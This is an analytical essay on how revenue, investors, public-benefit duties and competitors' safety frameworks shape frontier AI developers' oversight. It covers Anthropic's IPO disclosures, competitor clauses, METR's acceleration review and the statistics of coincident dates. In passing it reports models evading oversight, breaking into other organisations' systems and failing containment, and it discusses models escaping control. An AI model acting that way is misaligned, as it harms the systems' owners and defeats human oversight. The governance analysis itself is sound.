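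The US government is the clearest example of a customer that wanted fewer limits. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The episode shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales that a purely commercial company would have taken, although a limit on use isn't an investment in oversight.

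A good survey of business buyers would help more than any of these anecdotes. It would need to cover which tests buyers require, whether they have rejected a supplier for lacking them, and how much extra they would pay. Surveys of "responsible AI" spending by company size are less useful because most of the companies they cover use AI but don't develop it. These spending surveys should also report both the amount spent and its share of revenue, since a larger company can spend far more but devote a smaller share.

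### What investors and underwriters examine

Investors could influence oversight by asking about it before they invest, by making it a condition of funding, or by paying less for a stake in a developer that neglects it. Most of these conversations are private, so the public evidence is indirect.

PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data and analysis to investors, scored Anthropic in June on five dimensions.

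| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% |
| Capital efficiency | 20% |
| Governance optionality | 20% |
| Moat durability (how well it can keep rivals out) | 20% |
| Compute independence | 15% |

Safety isn't a separate dimension in this method. It could still affect the score, for example if an incident drove customers away, but an analyst using the method would have no particular reason to ask how much monitoring Anthropic does.

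Goldman Sachs leads the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale of shares. Under American securities law, investors can sue underwriters over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, and the banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This gives them a strong reason to make sure Anthropic describes its dangers, but much less reason to make sure it reduces them.

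The prospectus fits that incentive. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus when that company went public. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that are getting better at evading oversight. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. A prospectus is meant to describe risks in those terms, so the length of the section is weak evidence of how much oversight investors wanted.

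Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. On 18 November, the company sold them at $83 each, above its proposed range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

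SpaceX owns xAI, whose safety framework got a D from the Future of Life Institute. If investors insisted on good oversight, SpaceX should have found it harder to raise money than Anthropic. But its investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business, so xAI's safeguards may not have mattered much to them.

Other developers have told investors less. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has warned in its annual reports since 2019 that ethical problems with AI could damage its brands and reduce demand, and Meta tells investors that its AI work could harm its reputation. Both companies present safety as a business risk in these warnings, without committing to any amount of testing.

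Pressure from investors can also weaken oversight. Mills argues that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep releasing better models to justify their valuations, and that the rewards for speed far exceed those for caution. Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, where it says that its success largely depends on having the best frontier models and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability" to develop the corresponding safety measures. A prospectus lists things that could happen, so this isn't an admission that Anthropic has already skimped on safety, but the company itself is linking commercial success to weaker oversight.

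Ordinary shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to spend more or less on safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other investors can't outvote them on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the directors.

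### Safety as a political cost

Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences. It nevertheless expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out.

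This counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's conduct, since a company that valued safety only as a selling point would probably say less about it once the subject became a liability. However, the backlash is against Anthropic's public statements, and a developer can avoid that by publishing less while testing just as much.

Anthropic is aware that lawsuits create the same incentive. Chakravorti notes the company's warning that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

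### When growth makes failure more expensive

A large customer base gives even a selfish company a reason to invest in oversight. Suppose one task in ten million fails badly and costs the developer $100,000, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would prevent half of these failures. At a billion tasks a year, there are 100 failures and the safeguard would save $5 million, so it isn't worth buying. If use grows 14-fold, as Anthropic's revenue did, there are 1,400 failures and the safeguard saves $70 million.

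The developer buys the safeguard once it pays for itself. By then the number of people harmed has also grown, so the purchase date doesn't show whether the developer was concerned about customers or profits.

The two motives justify different amounts of spending on preventing catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand is worth $10 billion to the world, but at most $1.5 billion to the owners of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the same safeguard would have been worth at most $380 million to its owners. Growth has therefore given Anthropic's owners almost four times as much financial reason to prevent such a disaster, but the safeguard is still worth only 15% as much to them as to the world.

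Insurers could close some of that gap by requiring good safeguards before they sell cover. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are therefore unlikely to set safeguard requirements for that risk.

To show that fear of costly failures drives oversight, we would want internal calculations like the ones above, or monitoring budgets that managers set from sales forecasts. The prospectus offers weaker evidence. In it, Anthropic tells investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with its agents and that the limits on liability in its contracts may not hold, according to Franzen. Anthropic also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information in October about subjects including product safety and security. These are good reasons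 for a growing company to monitor more, but they don't show that Anthropic did.

By contrast, one disclosure shows oversight increasing Anthropic's liabilities. Some of the company's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. Anthropic accepted this financial risk to have outsiders test its models, and figures for computing power or staff would not include that cost.

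Expected commercial growth doesn't explain OpenAI's recent spending very well, because the monitoring the company added in August 2026 mainly covers internal work, where the number of customers makes little difference.

### A duty to balance profit and public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh more than profit. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says it must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

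The duty doesn't rank these interests or require any particular amount of oversight. It mainly protects directors who choose to spend money on safety, since stockholders would find it hard to argue that the directors should have maximised profit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the duty, so people harmed by a model can't use it against the company.

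Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has a lot of freedom to decide how to measure its own success, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. There are few precedents, since the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and none sells anything as dangerous.

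Delaware also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects. Daniela Amodei writes in her introduction to the 2026 report that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and the report closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Chakravorti complains that the company's disclosures describe effort more than results. He proposes a second document covering who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. That would be more useful for judging oversight than a general account of benefits, because it would show whether anyone at Anthropic can act on the duty.

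### Framework dates beside funding dates

If funding drives what developers promise, safety frameworks should come out around the same time as investments. Three frameworks came out very close to major investments.

| Framework | Published | Investment | Announced | Gap | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy | 19 September 2023 | Amazon, up to $4 billion | 25 September 2023 | Policy 6 days earlier | New commitments |
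| OpenAI's second framework | 15 April 2025 | Round led by SoftBank, up to $40 billion | 31 March 2025 | Framework 15 days later | Mostly loosened |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | $30 billion round | 12 February 2026 | Policy 12 days later | Mostly loosened |

The last column relies on Zhu's comparison of the texts.

There are several weaknesses in the cynical reading that developers make promises to attract money and loosen them once they have it. Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations display rules to win resources would predict something similar, though.

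The funding announcements don't show when investors decided or paid. Large deals take weeks or months to negotiate, and investors may have seen a draft of the framework during that time. Amazon invested only $1.25 billion at first and the rest in March 2024. OpenAI was due to receive most of its $40 billion at the end of 2025, and SoftBank could reduce its share if OpenAI hadn't restructured by then. OpenAI therefore still depended on investors for most of that money when it loosened its framework in April.

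Each framework came out close to another event. Anthropic published its first policy six weeks before the UK's AI safety summit. OpenAI published its second framework the day before it released o3, which it had to assess under some set of rules, so the launch explains the timing at least as well as the funding round does.

The pattern weakens further when more funding rounds are included. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024, weakening most of the commitments it changed, before Amazon announced another $4 billion investment on 22 November. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion without publishing a new version for months before or after. Developers raise money so often that some policy changes are likely to fall close to a funding round by chance.

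No executive or investor involved in these deals appears to have said publicly that a funding round influenced a framework. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained version 3.0 to Time by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post is critical of Anthropic and says nobody forced it to drop its promise. Kaplan's reason is partly commercial, since a company that falls behind its rivals will find it harder to raise money, but he didn't mention investors.

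### The months before the share sale

Anthropic's share sale allows a cleaner comparison than these private rounds because the company had to follow a public timetable. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its safety policy took effect on 8 July. On 17 September, less than six weeks before the prospectus became public, it released its measurements of computing power and agent oversight.

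This fits the prediction that a developer will publish policies and figures before it raises money. But during those months Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which was unlikely to impress investors. These disclosures are not strong evidence of unusual openness, because Anthropic would have had to tell investors about serious incidents anyway.

Anthropic also restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, less than two months before it submitted the draft. A company interested only in its share price would have wanted to show as much growth as possible at that time. But Franzen reports that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply, so it could probably sell whatever capacity Mythos didn't use.

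The other half of the prediction is that staff and computing power for oversight will jump after the money arrives. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so from 2027 outsiders will be able to compare any oversight figures it releases with its revenue. Even a clear jump wouldn't prove that Anthropic had been waiting for the money. Mowshowitz calculates that by October it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It could have used some of that cash to pay for more testers long before it sold shares to the public, even though it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

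## How competitors' conduct affects safeguards

Competitors can affect a developer's oversight even when its revenue stays the same. When OpenAI shortened its testing in 2025, testers blamed competition, though OpenAI said the reason was efficiency. Developers' written safety frameworks are stronger evidence, because several state that the developer may relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

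### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework covering cases in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of danger. It must announce the change, keep overall risk from rising meaningfully, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that its safeguards are stronger.

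Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect similar models. The clause's conditions don't apply to this judgement, although OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Someone who looks only for a formal announcement could therefore miss a case in which a rival's weak safeguards made it easier for OpenAI to release a model.

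By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks. At least six of them referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Developer | Clause since | How a rival's model can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
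| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security (wording of September 2025) |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include rivals' models |
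| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards under the conditions above |

Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's wording can have a larger effect than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause relaxes the safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold. Under Meta's definition, a rival's release could mean that Meta's model never crosses the threshold, so Meta would have no relaxation to announce.

### The case for relaxing

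Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone plan a certain attack, and a second developer has an equally capable model with good safeguards. If attackers can use the rival's model, the second developer's safeguards prevent very little. Its staff could do more good on other work, and its customers put up with delays and refusals for almost no benefit.

Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, and they think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible because it is easier than estimating a model's total danger. Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic justify the comparison with rivals in their frameworks. None of the six mentions the competitive disadvantage of stricter safeguards, which is an obvious further reason to want such a clause.

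Other industries use marginal risk too. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Unlike a transport company, which has to match a good standard under that principle, an AI developer with a competitor clause may compare itself with a bad one. Williams and colleagues point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers.

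The argument also depends on how many attackers know about the rival's model and can use it. Suppose 100 people want to carry out the attack, and each has a 1% chance of success with a model that helps. If all of them know about the rival's model and can use it, we should expect one success whatever the second developer does. If only 60 do, we should expect 0.6 successes if the second developer keeps its safeguards and one if it drops them, an increase of two thirds. Dropping them can increase the danger even if everyone knows about the rival's model, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

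The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. The existence of a rival with 10 million users doesn't protect the 100 million people who use another company's product.

The argument applies even less well to loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model would roughly double the risk, and several escaped models could make one another more dangerous.

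### How the standard falls for everyone

To use its clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. All of this is hard to establish from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would have had little chance of being sure about another company's model. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to overestimate the danger of a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards. Joint evaluations, which developers have occasionally carried out, would help establish the first two points.

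Even if each developer accurately assesses the risk it adds, the total can grow large. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total danger by 5%, which it considers small. The danger is then 28% higher than at the start, and after two more rounds it has doubled. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It happens because each developer compares itself with a world that already includes the others' relaxations. A fixed baseline would expose the accumulation. OpenAI uses one for part of its framework, where it measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021.

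The standard can also fall suddenly, when one careless developer becomes the point of comparison for the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival gives limited protection against this. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attacks, a developer whose safeguards stop 99% could lower that to 51% and still keep the promise, while letting through 49 times as many attacks as before. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

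Developers have some selfish reasons for restraint. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then dropped the protection could hardly claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Some courts have also held several companies liable for the same injury when no single company's precautions would have prevented it, as with workers exposed to asbestos at several mines.

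### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version allowed this if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, which made this exception unnecessary.

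GovAI describes the central commitment of the earlier versions as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic had made this promise without waiting for anyone else.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It opens with the industry-wide recommendations, and an appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now promises to delay only while it has a significant lead. The delay commitment is one of many that it weakened, removed or moved. The new rule closely resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

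Anthropic also added three things.

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, on which Anthropic grades its own progress.
- Risk reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.
- Outside reviewers assess some of those reports, and Anthropic's rules cover how it selects them and what access they get.

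Some of the first roadmap goals were easy to reach. By 2 April, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It had also met the goal of launching a set of ambitious "moonshot" research projects. That goal did not require the projects to produce results, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for them.

The outside reviews have been more demanding. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. By then, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of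 reviewers. Outside review improves oversight, because earlier readers of the policy had no comparable check on Anthropic's reasoning. But a critical review only informs people of a danger, so it does not replace the old promise, which was supposed to stop the work.

#### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main reason was that one careful company can't keep the world safe if the others continue development. If one of three equally advanced developers paused for six months, the other two would still release their dangerous models on schedule, and the most careful company would lose influence over research and policy. Google DeepMind had used similar reasoning in September 2025, when it wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

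This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of losing control of its model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 2.97%. If one of them pauses, the chance falls to 1.99%, a reduction of about a third, provided that the pause doesn't make the others more reckless.

Anthropic also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. When expensive duties depend on an ambiguous threshold, a company has an incentive to decide that its model is just below it. But Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds and kept its promise to pause.

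Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. People had relied on such promises when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it didn't break a contract. But competition would make a promise to pause hard to keep, and a promise that lapses under competition never gave the people relying on it much assurance.

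Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the beginning and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's "fundamental design principle". A flexible policy lets a company respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but it also makes it much harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken it. If Anthropic signals that it won't hold back alone, its rivals have less reason to hold back too, and legislators may take other developers' promises less seriously.

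Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest case in which a frontier developer loosened a major commitment and gave its rivals' conduct as a reason. Nothing in the new policy shows that Anthropic spent less on oversight afterwards.

### The calls to slow down

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

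Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
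2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed by itself to the first step, which could make a slowdown verifiable but doesn't cause one. The second step, which would, depends on rivals and partly on governments, because competition law restricts what companies may agree with each other. Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to take the second step by itself, since it told investors in its prospectus that its success largely depends on having the best frontier models.

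Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A common limit on the pace of development would suit whichever company was ahead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably, which is harder to explain if the plan mainly helped Anthropic. Still, a company can respond favourably without giving anything up.

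*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from Amodei's essay: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing in general. A law would also bind rivals, so it would remove Anthropic's main reason for not acting alone.

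OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn, and Anthropic didn't join it in August. This is some evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. However, each pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own containment and lasted about two weeks or less, a far smaller sacrifice than a year's delay.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and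 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary research.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these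 matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the speed-up is about ten times. Oversight staff would need a similar boost to keep up with that much work.

#### A threshold at two

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, a model reaches it when Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

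In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

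In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so the outcome depended on Anthropic's judgement about itself.

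#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

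Because some of the evidence is hidden, readers have to trust METR on part of its conclusion. METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers is reasonable for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also have reason to keep the evidence secret.

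#### Beside the call to slow down

METR's figure covers October 2025 to October 2026, and about eleven of those twelve months came before Amodei's essay. The dates therefore don't quite support the conclusion that Anthropic was asking others to slow down while it sped up. Amodei had also named the acceleration as his first reason for writing the essay. METR's finding confirms his description of the problem but doesn't show what Anthropic did in response.

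Anthropic wrote in September that it would expect its measurements of pace to shift if developers coordinated. This suggests it had no plan to change them much on its own. A second assessment covering the months after September would be a better test. If Anthropic's pace stayed the same or rose without an agreement, the essay would have had no visible effect on that pace.

### Copying safeguards and disclosures

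Developers can also raise one another's standards by competing on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The best evidence that a developer copied a rival's safeguard is its own acknowledgement, since the two could have adopted similar safeguards at about the same time for another reason.

| Practice | Earlier developer | Later developer | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI writes that its reports parallel Anthropic's |
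| Criteria for choosing which dangers to track | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI credits Meta's framework in part |
| Publishing a curve of pretraining loss | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 | Anthropic says it is responding "in kind" |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Dates and similar content |
| Clauses about rivals' weaker safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, early 2025 | Dates and similar content |

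OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its framework that it borrowed two ideas from rivals' policies, but both concern how to organise decisions and neither required much spending.

Companies rarely publish their pretraining loss curves. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's curve in November. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve on 4 December but pointed out drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within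 the limit and still make its models much more capable. The exchange shows that one company's openness can prompt another's within weeks, but neither company had yet agreed to a limit.

Embedded evaluators would be a more important case, because they take up staff time and can publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic committed to them about two months before OpenAI announced its four assessors, and Altman welcomed Amodei's proposal in between. But OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in and prepare for an Illinois audit law. If internal records showed that OpenAI first approached the assessors before mid-September, that would rule out Anthropic's commitment as the cause.

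The clauses about rivals, which permit a developer to do less, seem to have spread in the same way as the safeguards. Anthropic broadened its version in October 2024, and within six months five other developers had published frameworks that referred to rivals' models in some form. Developers may have copied this permission as readily as they copied new safeguards, but the sequence might also be a coincidence or a response to the same pressure. OpenAI credited its rivals for other parts of its framework but not for this one.

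## Separating causes that occur together

Timing alone rarely shows why a developer added a safeguard, because risk, revenue, funding, legal duties and competition often increase together. If a developer releases a stronger model, gains customers, raises money and comes under a new law within a few months, any safeguard it adds during that time could be a response to several of these changes.

### Why more use means more risk

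Risk and expected revenue are especially hard to tell apart. A simple formula shows why:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity

Suppose customers use a model a billion times a year, one use in 100 million goes badly wrong, and each failure does $1 million of damage. We should expect ten failures and $10 million of harm a year. If use doubles, expected harm doubles to $20 million, and revenue probably rises a lot too. The exposure problem is that if the developer then doubles its monitoring, it may be doing so to keep up with the danger or to protect its sales.

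Expected harm also reaches $20 million if use stays the same but a new version of the model is twice as likely to fail. Extra monitoring is then better evidence that the developer is responding to risk, since sales haven't grown. It still doesn't prove that the developer is concerned for the public, because failures can cost the developer money.

A company that cares only about profit can have good reason to invest in safety as it grows. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice to a traveller, increase in proportion to use, and the firms, not the provider, bear the direct cost. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest less than is best for the industry, because its fees don't capture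 the whole benefit.

We can simplify Tsoy's cost formula to see how much growth should raise this investment. Let accidents cost *b*/*n* per use, where *n* is the amount of safety work, and let each unit of safety work cost *k*. With *U* uses, the total cost is *Ub*/*n* + *kn*, which is lowest at

*n* = √(*Ub*/*k*).

Under Tsoy's model, if use grows 14-fold, as Anthropic's revenue did, the company should do √14, or about 3.7, times as much safety work. Suppose a regulator counts the harm to everyone and puts the cost of each accident at 100 times what the company pays. The regulator would want ten times as much safety work at every date, but that amount would also grow by a factor of 3.7. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the growth rate whether a company is acting out of concern for the public or for profit. They could tell from the level, but only if they knew what accidents cost the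 company. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

### Cases where risk and revenue differ

Models that a developer uses only internally have no customers, but they can be very dangerous. Suppose staff use a research model a million times a year, a thousandth as often as customers use the model above. If one use in 100,000 goes wrong and each failure does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, ten times as much as from the product. A developer that follows risk would then monitor the research model more heavily than the product, while one that follows sales would mostly ignore it, although the lawsuits and bad publicity an internal failure can cause give even that developer some reason to monitor it. Heavy monitoring of an internal model is better evidence that a developer follows risk if it never plans to sell the model, because early monitoring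 of a future product may just be preparation for its launch.

Some dangerous abilities have little commercial value. Few legitimate customers will pay for a model because it can help with biological weapons, so careful tests of that ability bring in little revenue. But companies do want models that can find flaws in their software, so a high score on a hacking test can also serve as advertising. Spending on biological tests is therefore better evidence that a developer is responding to risk than the same spending on cybersecurity tests.

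Safeguards that reduce sales are useful evidence of concern about risk if the developer expected to lose money. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview when it may have been short of chips, so it could have given up fewer sales than it seemed to. How a company lifts such a restriction can help show its motive. If it opens access when new chips arrive, without improving its safeguards, it was probably short of capacity. If it had spare chips all along but waits until better safeguards pass their tests, risk is the better explanation.

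### How often dates coincide by luck

Even unrelated events often fall close together. Suppose a developer raises money every 180 days, and we count a revision of its safety framework as "near" a funding round if the two are within 30 days of each other. These windows cover 60 of every 180 days, so we would expect about a third of revisions to count as near a round by chance.

Suppose the developer makes five revisions at times that have nothing to do with funding. The probability that none is near a round is (2/3)⁵ = 32/243, or about 0.13. The probability that exactly one is near a round is 5 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁴ = 80/243, or about 0.33. The probability of two or more is therefore

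1 − 0.13 − 0.33 = 0.54.

So two matches out of five tell us almost nothing. Even three would happen by luck about a fifth of the time.

This calculation assumes that funding rounds are evenly spaced, that a revision is equally likely on any date, and that each revision's date is independent of the others. It also assumes that we chose the 30-day limit before looking at the dates. With a limit of seven days, the probability of two or more matches falls to about 0.05. Someone who tries several limits and reports only the most striking result can easily present a coincidence as a finding. But a very short limit may miss real effects, since companies can take months to negotiate a deal or rewrite a framework.

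The least realistic assumption is that the revisions are independent. According to Zhu's list, Anthropic published five of its nine versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020), which uses similar methods to compare series of events, notes that the simple calculation needs extra assumptions when events depend on one another. The last column of the table shows how much this can matter. It assumes that the five revisions come in two clusters, one of three and one of two, and that each cluster is either entirely near a round or entirely away from one.

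| Revisions near a funding round | Probability if independent | Probability if clustered |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | 54% | 56% |
| At least three | 21% | 33% |
| At least four | 5% | 11% |
| All five | 0.4% | 11% |

A perfect match would be very strong evidence if the revisions were independent, but clustering makes one about 27 times as likely to occur by chance.

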